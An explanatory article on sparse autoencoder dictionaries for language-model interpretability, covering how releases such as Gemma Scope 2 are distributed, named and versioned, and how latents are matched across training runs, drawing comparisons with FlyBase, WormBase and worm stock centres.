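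Google uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a public site for model files, without needing a stock centre to accept them. The site does not select dictionaries for their scientific value. The team did its own checks, measuring how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, how often latents were active, and how well a language model could use a label to predict when a latent would be active. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. The CGC also relies on donors to report the genotype, but its staff look at the worms before sending them out.

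Researchers led from Fudan University released Llama Scope in 2024. It has 256 dictionaries for a single model, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. Qwen Scope supplies SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone who wants to use these smaller collections alongside Gemma Scope 2 also has to work out which hook points, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels are close enough to compare.

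### Loading, browsing and running

A dictionary file contains only a set of tables, so using it requires software that applies them correctly. SAELens, an open-source Python library, can download and set up an SAE with one command. The user names a release and an SAE within it, and the library looks up the file in its own list.

The software has to match the SAE's design. Gemma Scope 2 mostly uses JumpReLU, which sets a latent's value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent during training. In the toy dictionary from the first section, latent 3 had a value of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, its correct value would be zero, but software that applied an ordinary ReLU would report 0.5. The user would see too many active latents and get no error message.

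Users also depend on the documentation. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B has several apparent mistakes. Its example code requests layer 12 from a folder that should contain only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, and the text says the SAEs in that folder were trained on the pretrained 270M model. The page also lists a folder of cross-layer transcoders, after saying that these exist only for the 270M and 1B models. Layer 12 is one of the four selected layers in the 270M model, so someone probably copied the text from that model's page. Requesting the wrong layer will probably just produce an error, but a user could repeat the wrong model name in a paper.

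Neuronpedia had an interactive demo of Gemma Scope 2 ready on the day of the announcement. Google recommends the site for seeing what kinds of latents each dictionary contains. Preparing a full set of browsable pages, or dashboards, takes more work than uploading weights, because someone has to run the model over a large body of text to collect examples for each latent, and usually pay for automated interpretation. A collection of thousands of dictionaries can therefore include many that users can download but not browse.

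Neuronpedia also offers bulk exports of its activations, labels and other data, which run to several terabytes. Researchers can use an export to search or rescore all the labels in a dictionary without requesting each latent from the website. If the site ever closed, downloaded copies could also serve as a backup, as the CGC's frozen copy in Colorado does.

Exports don't help a researcher who wants to test a new sentence on a model as large as R1. At two bytes per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte AI chips can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University and supported by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers remote access to models of this size. They write an experiment with the NNsight library and send it to NDIF, whose servers run it on a model already in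 memory and return the results. Unlike an ordinary chatbot service, NDIF lets researchers read and change the model's activations.

NDIF resembles a shared telescope more than a stock centre, since users bring their experiments to the instrument. Biology has some services like this. *Brief guide to Drosophila maintenance and husbandry* lists on-site screening among the services of the Vienna Drosophila Resource Center. A study that used NDIF should record the date and the model and software versions the servers were running, because users don't control when those versions change.

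### Files that change under the same name

Unlike living strains, files don't mutate or die in transit. The Gemma Scope 2 licence, CC BY 4.0, also lets anyone pass on copies with credit, whereas the CGC forbids users to share its strains outside their own organisation without written consent. But the owner of a Hugging Face repository can replace a file without changing its name or address. The site gives each version of a repository its own code, called a commit hash, but users who don't specify one get the latest version. Two researchers who download an SAE from the same address six months apart can therefore get different parameters without noticing.

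A checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, shows within seconds or minutes whether two copies match, whereas test crosses take several weeks. It can't show whether the original was any good or matched its description.

The studied model can change too, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in July 2026, and software may load an old dictionary into the new version without an error. The loading code can also change. In its instructions for Gemma Scope 2, Google tells users to install SAELens but doesn't specify a version, so they get the current one. A later version might handle a design differently or point the same short name to another file.

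Storing an old dictionary takes only disk space, which costs little, so there is rarely a good reason to delete one, even if a better version exists. The old strains that counted against the Mid-America centre, by contrast, needed fresh food every few weeks. Services such as NDIF are closer to Bloomington's position. Every model they keep in memory takes up expensive hardware, so they have to decide which ones enough people still use.

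### A release record for one dictionary

The CGC sends each strain with an information sheet that gives its genotype, visible traits, growing conditions, derivation and a reference. A dictionary needs a similar record. The one below is for an SAE from Gemma Scope 2, trained on the residual stream at layer 17 of the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. The entries come from McDougall and colleagues and from Google's Hugging Face page, except those marked "to add".

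| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | JumpReLU SAE with about 64,000 latents; medium sparsity, meaning a target of 30–60 active latents per token (exact figure in the accompanying configuration file) |
| Files | Google's Hugging Face repository for Gemma 3 4B chat, folder "resid_post"; commit and checksum to add |
| Studied model | Gemma 3 4B, chat version; exact revision to add |
| Hook point | Residual stream after the MLP, layer 17, counting the first layer as 0 |
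| Training data | First, text like that used to pretrain Gemma 3 (not public); then Gemma's own responses to prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Seed | To add; the team trained extra seeds for only one combination of size and sparsity |
| Normalisation | The team rescaled activations by a fixed number during training, then adjusted the weights to compensate; users should supply unscaled activations |
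| Code | SAELens; version to add |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 for the SAE; Google's separate Gemma terms for the model |
| Known faults | The page's example requests a layer that should not be in this folder; the page also attributes the folder to the pretrained 270M model |
| Successor | None entered; if one appears, a link to it and the reason for the change |

A user can add the commit, checksum and SAELens version when downloading the file. Google can more easily supply the seed and the exact revision of Gemma 3, and could have recorded both automatically when training began. The training-data entry will probably stay incomplete, so another group could reuse this SAE exactly but not retrain it under the same conditions.

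Many faults will appear only when people use the dictionary, so someone has to keep the record open and answer reports. Google's page does give a named contact. If the team fixes a fault by retraining, it should publish the new SAE under a new name and leave the old files in place, much as the worm laboratory renamed VC1715 after altering it. A published finding about latent 12,000 refers to a direction in one specific file, and latent 12,000 in the retrained SAE may respond to something else.

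## Giving features and model locations stable names

Each gene in FlyBase has a number and a name. The number for *white*, FBgn0003996, contains no information about the gene, so no discovery about *white* can make it misleading. Names do contain information, and researchers revise them as they learn more or disagree about which is best. Dictionaries of features need both kinds of label, and so do the places inside a model where researchers read activations.

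### Numbers that stay and names that change

According to FlyBase's *Identifiers*, an identifier consists of FB, two letters for the type of object (gn for a gene, al for an allele, st for a stock) and usually seven digits. A gene keeps its number when it is renamed, but curators issue a new number when they change their view of what the record covers. They give a new number to the merged record when two records turn out to describe the same gene, and to both genes when one record turns out to describe two. The old numbers stay attached to the new records as secondary identifiers, so people can still search for them.

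WormBase began identifying genes by plain numbers in 2004, after years of trouble with gene names. Worm geneticists had named genes after mutants, such as *unc-10* for uncoordinated movement. The genome project then added names based on position, so *unc-10* was also T10A3.1, the first predicted gene on a piece of DNA called T10A3. The curator who designed the new numbers describes the problems in acgt.me's *What's in a (gene) name?*. A gene discovered between F46H5.3 and F46H5.4 might be named F46H5.12, which didn't fit the order. One gene could get two names because the pieces of DNA overlapped. Researchers had also used *twk-18* for two different genes. *Unc-10* is now also WBGene00006750. Eight digits seemed excessive when worms had about 20,000 known genes, but with other species added, the numbers had passed 311,000 by WormBase's final release.

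When WormBase splits a gene, the gene nearer the start of the old one usually keeps the number and the other gets a new one, according to WormBase's *Revised Nomenclature*. This means fewer updates, but the number in an old paper may now refer to only part of what the researchers studied, and readers won't notice unless they check the number's history. FlyBase instead replaces the number, which is safer for anyone reading old papers.

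### One fly gene through a merge, a split and a new name

The fly gene *Polr2D* encodes part of RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into messenger RNA. Its neighbour *Ada2a* encodes part of a complex that modifies the proteins that DNA winds around. The two genes share their first stretch of DNA, and their proteins begin with the same 21 amino acids, so it was unclear whether curators should treat them as one gene or two.

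FlyBase's curators have both merged and split gene models, which are their accounts of where a gene starts and stops. The history on the *Polr2D* page begins with two models, CG31318 and CG31237. The curators merged them as CG33520 in release 4.1 of the genome annotation, then split CG33520 in release 5.43 into CG43662, now *Polr2D*, and CG43663, now *Ada2a*. They used new labels for the split instead of bringing back the original two. FlyBase's pages for these neighbouring genes give their current identifiers as FBgn0263757 for *Polr2D* and FBgn0263738 for *Ada2a*.

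Marygold, Alic and colleagues (2020), in *In silico identification of Drosophila melanogaster genes encoding RNA polymerase subunits*, counted 31 fly genes for parts of RNA polymerases. Nine had no proper name, and the other 22 followed several conventions, including the protein's weight and the name of the yeast or human counterpart. Marygold and colleagues proposed using the human system throughout, partly because the fly proteins resemble the human ones more closely than the yeast ones, and keeping the yeast names as searchable synonyms. *Rpb4*, which had the same name as its yeast counterpart, became *Polr2D* but kept its number under FlyBase's rule.

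A reader who finds "RPB4" in the title of a 2009 paper can therefore type it into FlyBase and reach the right page. FlyBase's *ID Validator* describes a separate tool for longer lists. The user pastes in old symbols or identifiers and gets a table of current ones. Green rows were already current, yellow rows needed updating, and red rows matched nothing. FBgn0053520, the old number for CG33520, returns two rows, one for each gene, with a warning. The user then has to work out from the paper which gene the experiment measured, which may be impossible if, say, the researchers used a probe for the stretch both genes share.

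Some labels are ambiguous for other reasons. CG7150 appears in the naming history of *Polr2D*, but Virtual Fly Brain's *Ada2a [FBgn0263738]*, an entry in an online atlas of the fly brain, lists it as a synonym of *Ada2a*. The Validator also can't update old identifiers from other databases. It recognises the protein database UniProt's Q8IN81 but not Q9VE67, so the user first has to update Q9VE67 at UniProt.

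The worm equivalent is WormBase's *Gene Name Sanitizer*, which gives dates for some name changes. The name *ref-1* belongs to one gene, but before April 27, 2005, it could also mean the gene now called *aly-1*. Readers need a paper's publication date to interpret the name, but the two genes have different ID numbers, WBGene00004334 and WBGene00000120. *WormBase in 2022* recommends running every gene list through the tool before analysis.

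### Who decides on a name

A fly gene normally keeps the name from the first peer-reviewed research paper about it. FlyBase's *Nomenclature* allows exceptions if researchers clearly prefer another name. Names must be unique, relevant and inoffensive, and they can't contain the gene's sequence coordinates. FlyBase's curators sometimes change names themselves, for example when two names are easy to confuse or a whole family needs a consistent scheme. FlyBase (2009), a running record of these changes, lists 4,164 genes.

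The fly researchers' board has a standing committee that advises on gene names. An earlier committee, set up in 2022 to review potentially offensive names, suggested renaming genes after their human counterparts where possible, so that *dunce* would become *Phosphodiesterase 4*. According to FlyBoard (2024), researchers who object to a name may use another as long as they make clear which gene they mean. They can do this easily by giving the gene's identifier.

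Worm researchers have to ask WormBase for a gene name before publication. If the gene belongs to an existing family, the laboratory responsible for that family also has input on the name. Sternberg and colleagues report that only 10,838 of the worm's 19,984 protein-coding genes have such a name. The rest have a number and a position-based label until somebody learns enough to suggest a better name.

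Journals vary in how strictly they require standard names. FlyBase's *Author Guidelines* can only ask authors to give an identifier or approved symbol and state which FlyBase release they used. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Journals Enforcing Standard Nomenclature* credits journals that include naming guidance in their instructions and require approved names in every article. In 2011 the journal *Genetics* was working with WormBase to link gene names in accepted papers to database pages. WormBase's *Instructions for Genetics* asked authors to list any new genes or strains because the linking software wouldn't otherwise recognise them.

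*microPublication Biology*, which published the proposal to rename *Rpb4*, goes further. According to its *For Authors*, a curator from the relevant database checks a paper's names and data after ordinary peer review, and the paper has to pass both rounds. Interpretability has no body with similar authority. A conference that wanted to enforce standard names would first need a registry to check them against.

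### What a Neuronpedia identifier contains

Neuronpedia is the nearest thing to such a registry. Its *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the format of an SAE's identifier as MODEL@LAYER-DESCRIPTION-AUTHOR. For example, GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB is an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. SAEs are grouped into sets, each covering one method and one kind of hook point across layers. This SAE belongs to the set RES-JB, which contains one SAE for each of the model's 12 layers. One or more sets make up a release, which usually accompanies a paper. The release P70D-SM, for instance, has separate sets for attention outputs, MLPs and the residual stream.

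Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* adds a number to identify a single latent, giving MODEL@SAE:INDEX. The site's web addresses and Python library use slashes instead, as in gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232, an example from the library's documentation.

| Part | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | The pretrained Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters | The exact revision of the weights |
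| 3 | Layer 3, counting the first layer as 0 | Nothing, if the reader knows where counting starts |
| gemmascope | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection | The version of the files |
| att | Attention | The exact place within the attention part of the layer |
| 16k | A dictionary of 16,384 latents | The sparsity level |
| 4232 | The latent's number in that dictionary | What the latent responds to |

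The middle section doesn't follow the official format, since it has no author and puts the collection name before the hook point. A program therefore can't reliably extract the hook point by splitting the identifier at the hyphens. The missing sparsity level would cause more trouble for Gemma Scope 2, because Google trained each standard size of SAE at two sparsity levels.

As long as the files stay the same, the identifier always picks out the same column of the decoder table D, along with the matching row of E and offset in a (using the notation of the first section). Anyone who loads the right file and takes number 4232 (the 4,233rd column, because counting starts at 0) gets the same direction.

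The number has no meaning beyond that. Suppose someone shuffles the latents, and let P be the table that puts a list into the new order and Pᵀ the table that restores the old one. ReLU treats each entry separately, so it makes no difference whether the shuffle comes before or after it:

(D Pᵀ) ReLU(P E x + P a) + b = D Pᵀ P z + b = D z + b = x̂

The shuffled dictionary gives exactly the same reconstruction. Even the toy dictionary with five latents has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 equally good numberings. The random starting point determines which one training produces, so latent 4232 in one SAE has no special connection with latent 4232 in another. To find a latent's counterpart in another SAE, if it has one, researchers have to compare the latents rather than their numbers.

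The identifier doesn't commit anyone to a concept either, because Neuronpedia stores explanations separately. Users can add their own explanations or vote for the ones they prefer. FlyBase similarly separates numbers from names, but none of Neuronpedia's explanations has official status. If a paper refers only to "the Shakespeare feature", readers may find several latents with that label and be unable to tell which one the paper describes.

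### The same SAE in SAELens

SAELens and Neuronpedia use different names for the same objects. To get Neuronpedia's GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB from SAELens, a user asks for the SAE blocks.9.hook_resid_pre in the release gpt2-small-res-jb. "Release" also means something different in the two systems, since Neuronpedia's single release P70D-SM corresponds to three releases in SAELens, one for each set.

The SAELens name is more exact about the location. "RES" could mean the residual stream before or after layer 9, while "resid_pre" means the stream as it enters the layer. But SAELens has no identifier for a single latent, so users pick one by its position in the loaded table. For many SAEs, the SAELens list also gives the Neuronpedia identifier, which works like a synonym on a gene page and lets a program translate between the two systems.

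### Names for places inside a model

The ending "hook_resid_pre" comes from TransformerLens, which gives equivalent locations the same name in every model it supports. In Hugging Face's standard code, GPT-2's layers are under "transformer.h" and Llama's are under "model.layers", so a script written to read layer 9 of one model will fail on the other.

TransformerLens traditionally made names uniform across models by rewriting each type of model in its own code. Someone had to rewrite every new architecture, and the rewritten model could give slightly different numbers from the original. Clément Dumas's nnterp library, built on NNsight, instead keeps Hugging Face's code and gives its parts uniform names. It runs quick checks when it loads a model.

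Uniform names can still be ambiguous. The residual stream leaving layer 8 is normally the same list of numbers as the stream entering layer 9, so one place has two correct names. Bloom's SAE reads the stream entering layer 9, but Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAE for layer 9 reads the stream leaving that layer. Two SAEs with "9" and "res" in their names can therefore be a full layer apart. "Att" can be ambiguous too, because the Gemma Scope SAE in the example reads the outputs of the separate attention heads before the layer combines them, while another group might use "att" for the combined result.

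Lin's interp-engine, released on August 31, 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to standardize these names. An interactive diagram shows where each of its 34 standard hook points is and how the software derives it. The software normally runs on vLLM, a program for serving models at high speed, so researchers can use the same names on large models without giving up much speed. By itself, vLLM exposes only the residual stream.

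Lin tested more than 50 models by comparing interp-engine's outputs with those of other interpretability engines and Hugging Face's code. Lin found several incorrect outputs in other engines and helped fix them. The announcement doesn't identify the engines or give the size of the errors, so it's hard to know whether they affected any published results. But two groups could have named the same hook point correctly and still recorded different activations, a good reason to state the software version along with the location. Lin has published the test scripts and plans to repeat the comparisons periodically.

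Agreement between engines shows that they read the same numbers, but not that a hook point plays the same role in two models, just as being third on a chromosome doesn't give two genes the same function. Interp-engine also adds another set of names to those of TransformerLens and nnterp, which researchers will presumably keep using. A registry could give each place in a model one record that lists all its names as synonyms, as FlyBase does for *Rpb4*.

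### Rules for a registry of dictionaries

The biological rules need some changes for dictionaries, because a latent is a fixed column in a particular file and can't merge or split. If researchers later conclude that two latents capture one feature or that one latent mixes two, a registry would have to keep those conclusions in separate feature records.

| What happens | FlyBase | WormBase | Suggested rule for dictionaries |
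|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers prefer another name | Number stays | Number stays | Identifier stays; old labels remain searchable, with dates |
| Two records turn out to be one | New number; both old ones become secondary | One number absorbs the other | Both latents keep their identifiers; one feature record lists both |
| One record turns out to be two | New numbers for both | One gene usually keeps the number | The latent keeps its identifier; two feature records list it |

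Feature records would depend on reliable matching, so a registry should probably start without them and leave space to add them later.

Retiring a name is simpler. FlyBase's software documentation describes a database function that takes an old gene number and returns a status, such as "current", "updated" or "split". An equivalent for SAEs could return "current", "superseded" or "withdrawn", with a link to any replacement. A withdrawn SAE's name must not be reused, or old citations will lead to the wrong directions. WormBase recommends a new name even when a laboratory deliberately re-creates an existing mutation, and retrained SAEs need new names too.

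Neuronpedia's identifiers also serve as both serial numbers and names. This is less risky than it was for worm genes, since the layer an SAE was trained on is known from the start. But people do make mistakes in documentation, as Google's page for Gemma 3 4B shows, and correcting a wrong model name inside an identifier would break every citation of it. Neuronpedia could avoid this by assigning each SAE a plain serial number and keeping identifiers such as GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB as readable names.

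Papers would then need to give the SAE's serial number and the latent's index, along with the file, model and software versions from the release record. If they discuss a label, they should also give its date, because users can add new labels. Programs should store the index as text, because Neuronpedia warns that it may not always be a whole number, as it currently is.

A web address alone is a poor citation, because the site may not last as long as the paper. WormBase has stopped publishing releases, but the Alliance of Genome Resources still uses its gene numbers. The Alliance lists the gene *unc-10* as WB:WBGene00006750, where the prefix "WB" identifies the database that issued the number. A similar prefix on Neuronpedia's identifiers would let another archive take them over unchanged.

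## Deciding when two features are the same

A registry can give every latent a permanent identifier without establishing whether latent 4,232 in one SAE captures the same feature as latent 118 in another. Biologists have a comparable problem matching genes across species. For each pair of genes, their databases record whether the two match and how many methods support that answer.

### Genes with a common ancestor

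Two genes in different species are orthologues if they descend from the same gene in the species' last common ancestor. The last common ancestor of flies and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and left no DNA, so biologists have to infer descent from living species. Some programs compare sequences directly, while others reconstruct family trees of genes, and they often give different answers.

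The Alliance of Genome Resources therefore combines them. The mouse database MGI, which takes its vertebrate orthologues from the Alliance's "stringent" set, lists 11 sources that the Alliance uses, including Ensembl Compara, OrthoFinder and PANTHER. A tool called DIOPT collects the predictions and, according to its documentation, gives each pair of genes a basic score equal to the number of methods that support it. DIOPT's original description, *An integrative approach to ortholog prediction for disease-focused and other functional studies*, describes three filters that users can choose from. Two require at least two or three supporting methods, respectively, unless a gene has no better match. The strictest keeps only the best-supported match for each gene.

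Vote counts are hard to compare between pairs of species because not every method covers every species. Six votes may be unanimous for one pair and barely a majority for another. Some methods also use older versions of a genome.

Still, every prediction is either right or wrong, because the two genes either share an ancestor or they don't. Nobody can look up the answer, and *The Quest for Orthologs benchmark service and consensus calls in 2020* (2020) lists this lack of ground truth among the difficulties of testing the methods. The Quest for Orthologs consortium maintains a reference set of proteins so that developers can at least compare their methods on the same input. A gene can also have more than one orthologue in another species. If a gene duplicated in the human lineage after the human and fly lineages split, both human copies are orthologues of the one fly gene.

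Two SAEs with different random starting points have no common ancestor. Their latents match if they capture the same feature of the model being studied, but researchers know about those features only through methods like SAEs. Further training is probably the closest equivalent to descent. When Smith and colleagues continued training their SAEs on chat data, each latent in the new version descended from the latent with the same number in the old one, although it may have come to respond to something else.

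### Cosine similarity and one-to-one matching

For two SAEs at the same hook point, researchers usually start by comparing directions. The cosine similarity of directions d and e is

cos(d, e) = (d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + … + dₙeₙ) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. SAE directions normally have length 1, so their cosine similarity is just their dot product. Latent 4 in the toy dictionary had the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a second SAE has a latent with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

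Researchers then often use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| A3 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Of the six possible ways to pair the features, the two best both match A1 with B1. Matching A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 0.92 + 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.97. Matching A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives 0.92 + 0.70 + 0.72 = 2.34, the highest total. A2 is matched with B3 instead of B2, its closest counterpart, because B2 is the only good match for A3.

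The algorithm has given every latent a partner, but it would have done so however low the similarities were, so researchers add a threshold. At 0.8, only A1 and B1 pass. At 0.71, A3 and B2 also pass. At 0.7, A2 and B3 pass too if the rule is "at least 0.7", but not if it is "more than 0.7".

A simpler method matches each latent in A to the nearest latent in B, even if that one is already matched. It matches both A2 and A3 to B2 and leaves B3 unmatched. At a threshold of 0.71, it matches all three of A's latents, while the Hungarian algorithm matches two.

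### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used one-to-one matching to test how much an SAE depends on its random seed. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the starting weights differed. They matched the encoder rows and the decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

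Only 42% of latents were shared. In a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it. Overlap was also higher for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for those that keep only the k largest activations.

Training more SAEs recovered some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents seemed quite meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its assigned partner in the second run was only about 0.1.

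Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They think another group's reported success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this shared seed. Anyone who matches published dictionaries without knowing their seeds could overlook the same effect.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same definition of a shared latent. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK SAEs keep only the largest entries across a batch of tokens, while ReLU SAEs use a sparsity penalty.

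| SAE type | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Shared (similarity also above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Even with reconstructions from the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, the model predicted text almost as well as with those from the reference. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a second run would find the same latents. Agreement on a latent's partner is also weak evidence that the two are the same feature. In one moderately similar pair, the language model labelled one latent as responding to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

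The proportion of latents that count as shared depends heavily on the threshold. For the BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3 8B with 50 million tokens, 73% of latents were shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. If a database recorded only "matched", its users couldn't tell which threshold had been applied.

The percentages may also make the small SAEs look better than they are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same number (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different seeds, so they probably shared one. On the other hand, the reference is not a true list of the model's features. Two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds would presumably disagree too, so the 29% probably shouldn't be judged against 100%.

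### Larger dictionaries and canonical units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find one definitive list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call the units on such a list canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now counted twice. They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its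 nearest counterparts had a similarity of around 0.3.

Leask and colleagues set the threshold for a close counterpart at 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope. They chose both after looking at the data, so even the same measure of similarity may need a different threshold for each model.

Where the two SAEs did overlap, Leask and colleagues often had to swap groups of latents instead of pairs. They linked any two latents whose similarity met the threshold and treated all connected latents as one group. In the worked example, requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 links A2 to both B2 and B3, and A3 to B2. Those four latents form one group, while A1 and B1 form another.

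"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete, but they are consistent with a known side effect of rewarding sparsity. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine latents can be sparser by giving each combination its own latent, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. It then has no separate latents for blue and square.

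### Same direction, different behaviour

Two latents can have the same direction and still activate on different text. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, latents with identical directions may never be active together, and latents at right angles may always be active together, in fixed proportion.

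Real SAEs are usually less extreme. Leask and colleagues found that the two measures were closely correlated for pairs of GPT-2 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.5. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which compares ways of training dictionaries on an image model, ranked the methods the same way whether it matched latents by direction or by the images that activated them. The choice of measure may therefore matter little for ranking methods, but it can still matter a lot for a claim about one pair of latents.

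Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested individual pairs by removing latents. The experiments used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings, with five SAEs from different seeds in each setting. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations and measured the change in the model's output, then did the same with the latent's Hungarian partner from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

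In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners, so even 12% is far better than chance. But in the 12% setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed.

Li also gives a cheaper check, which compares what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE was trained:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the latents' values across many tokens, and r is the overall strength of the second latent relative to the first. If r is 1 and both similarities are 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.195, below Li's limit of 0.25. If ρ falls to 0.6, the error rises to 0.86 and the pair fails, even though the directions are as close as before. On the first set of test images, this check gave a different result from the full test for at most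 34 pairs in any setting.

### Unstable latents in a reproducible region

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

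Gerasimov and colleagues found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, against Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents by decoder direction alone, let several latents share a counterpart, and used dictionaries that were half the size and came from a different model and hook point. Letting latents share counterparts probably explains little of the difference, since one-to-one matching gave nearly the same matches.

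The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing many of them had little effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did more damage. More training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

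The individual directions changed from run to run, but they occupied largely the same region. Suppose one SAE has latents with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another has (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). The highest similarity between a latent in one SAE and a latent in the other is 0.71, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.8. But both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions of one run's unstable latents and found that these directions also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs.

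Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data with 80 directions spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, whereas a typical latent for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Real models could produce unstable latents in the same way, although they don't claim this explains all of them.

The effective size of the subspace in GPT-2 small was roughly 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, or 59–65% of the full space. A random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large, so finding two unstable latents there is weak evidence that they respond to the same thing. Smaller shared subspaces, each containing a handful of latents, would be more useful to a database.

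### Matching across different models

Cosine similarity can't be used to compare features between most pairs of models. An activation is a list of 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, and even if the lists were the same length, their positions wouldn't correspond. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead ran the same text through both models and paired latents whose values rose and fell together. This method required both models to split text into the same tokens.

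They then tested whether the paired latents were arranged similarly in the two models. Their main measure finds the axes along which the two sets of directions line up best and averages the correlations. This average was 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second measure, based on the distances between latents within each model, gave only 0.195, but this was also far above the result for random pairings.

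These scores describe only the latents that remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents were matched to the same partner, which typically left about 20% of pairs. The scores are good evidence that two models can organise some concepts similarly, but a database couldn't use them to decide whether a particular latent has a counterpart.

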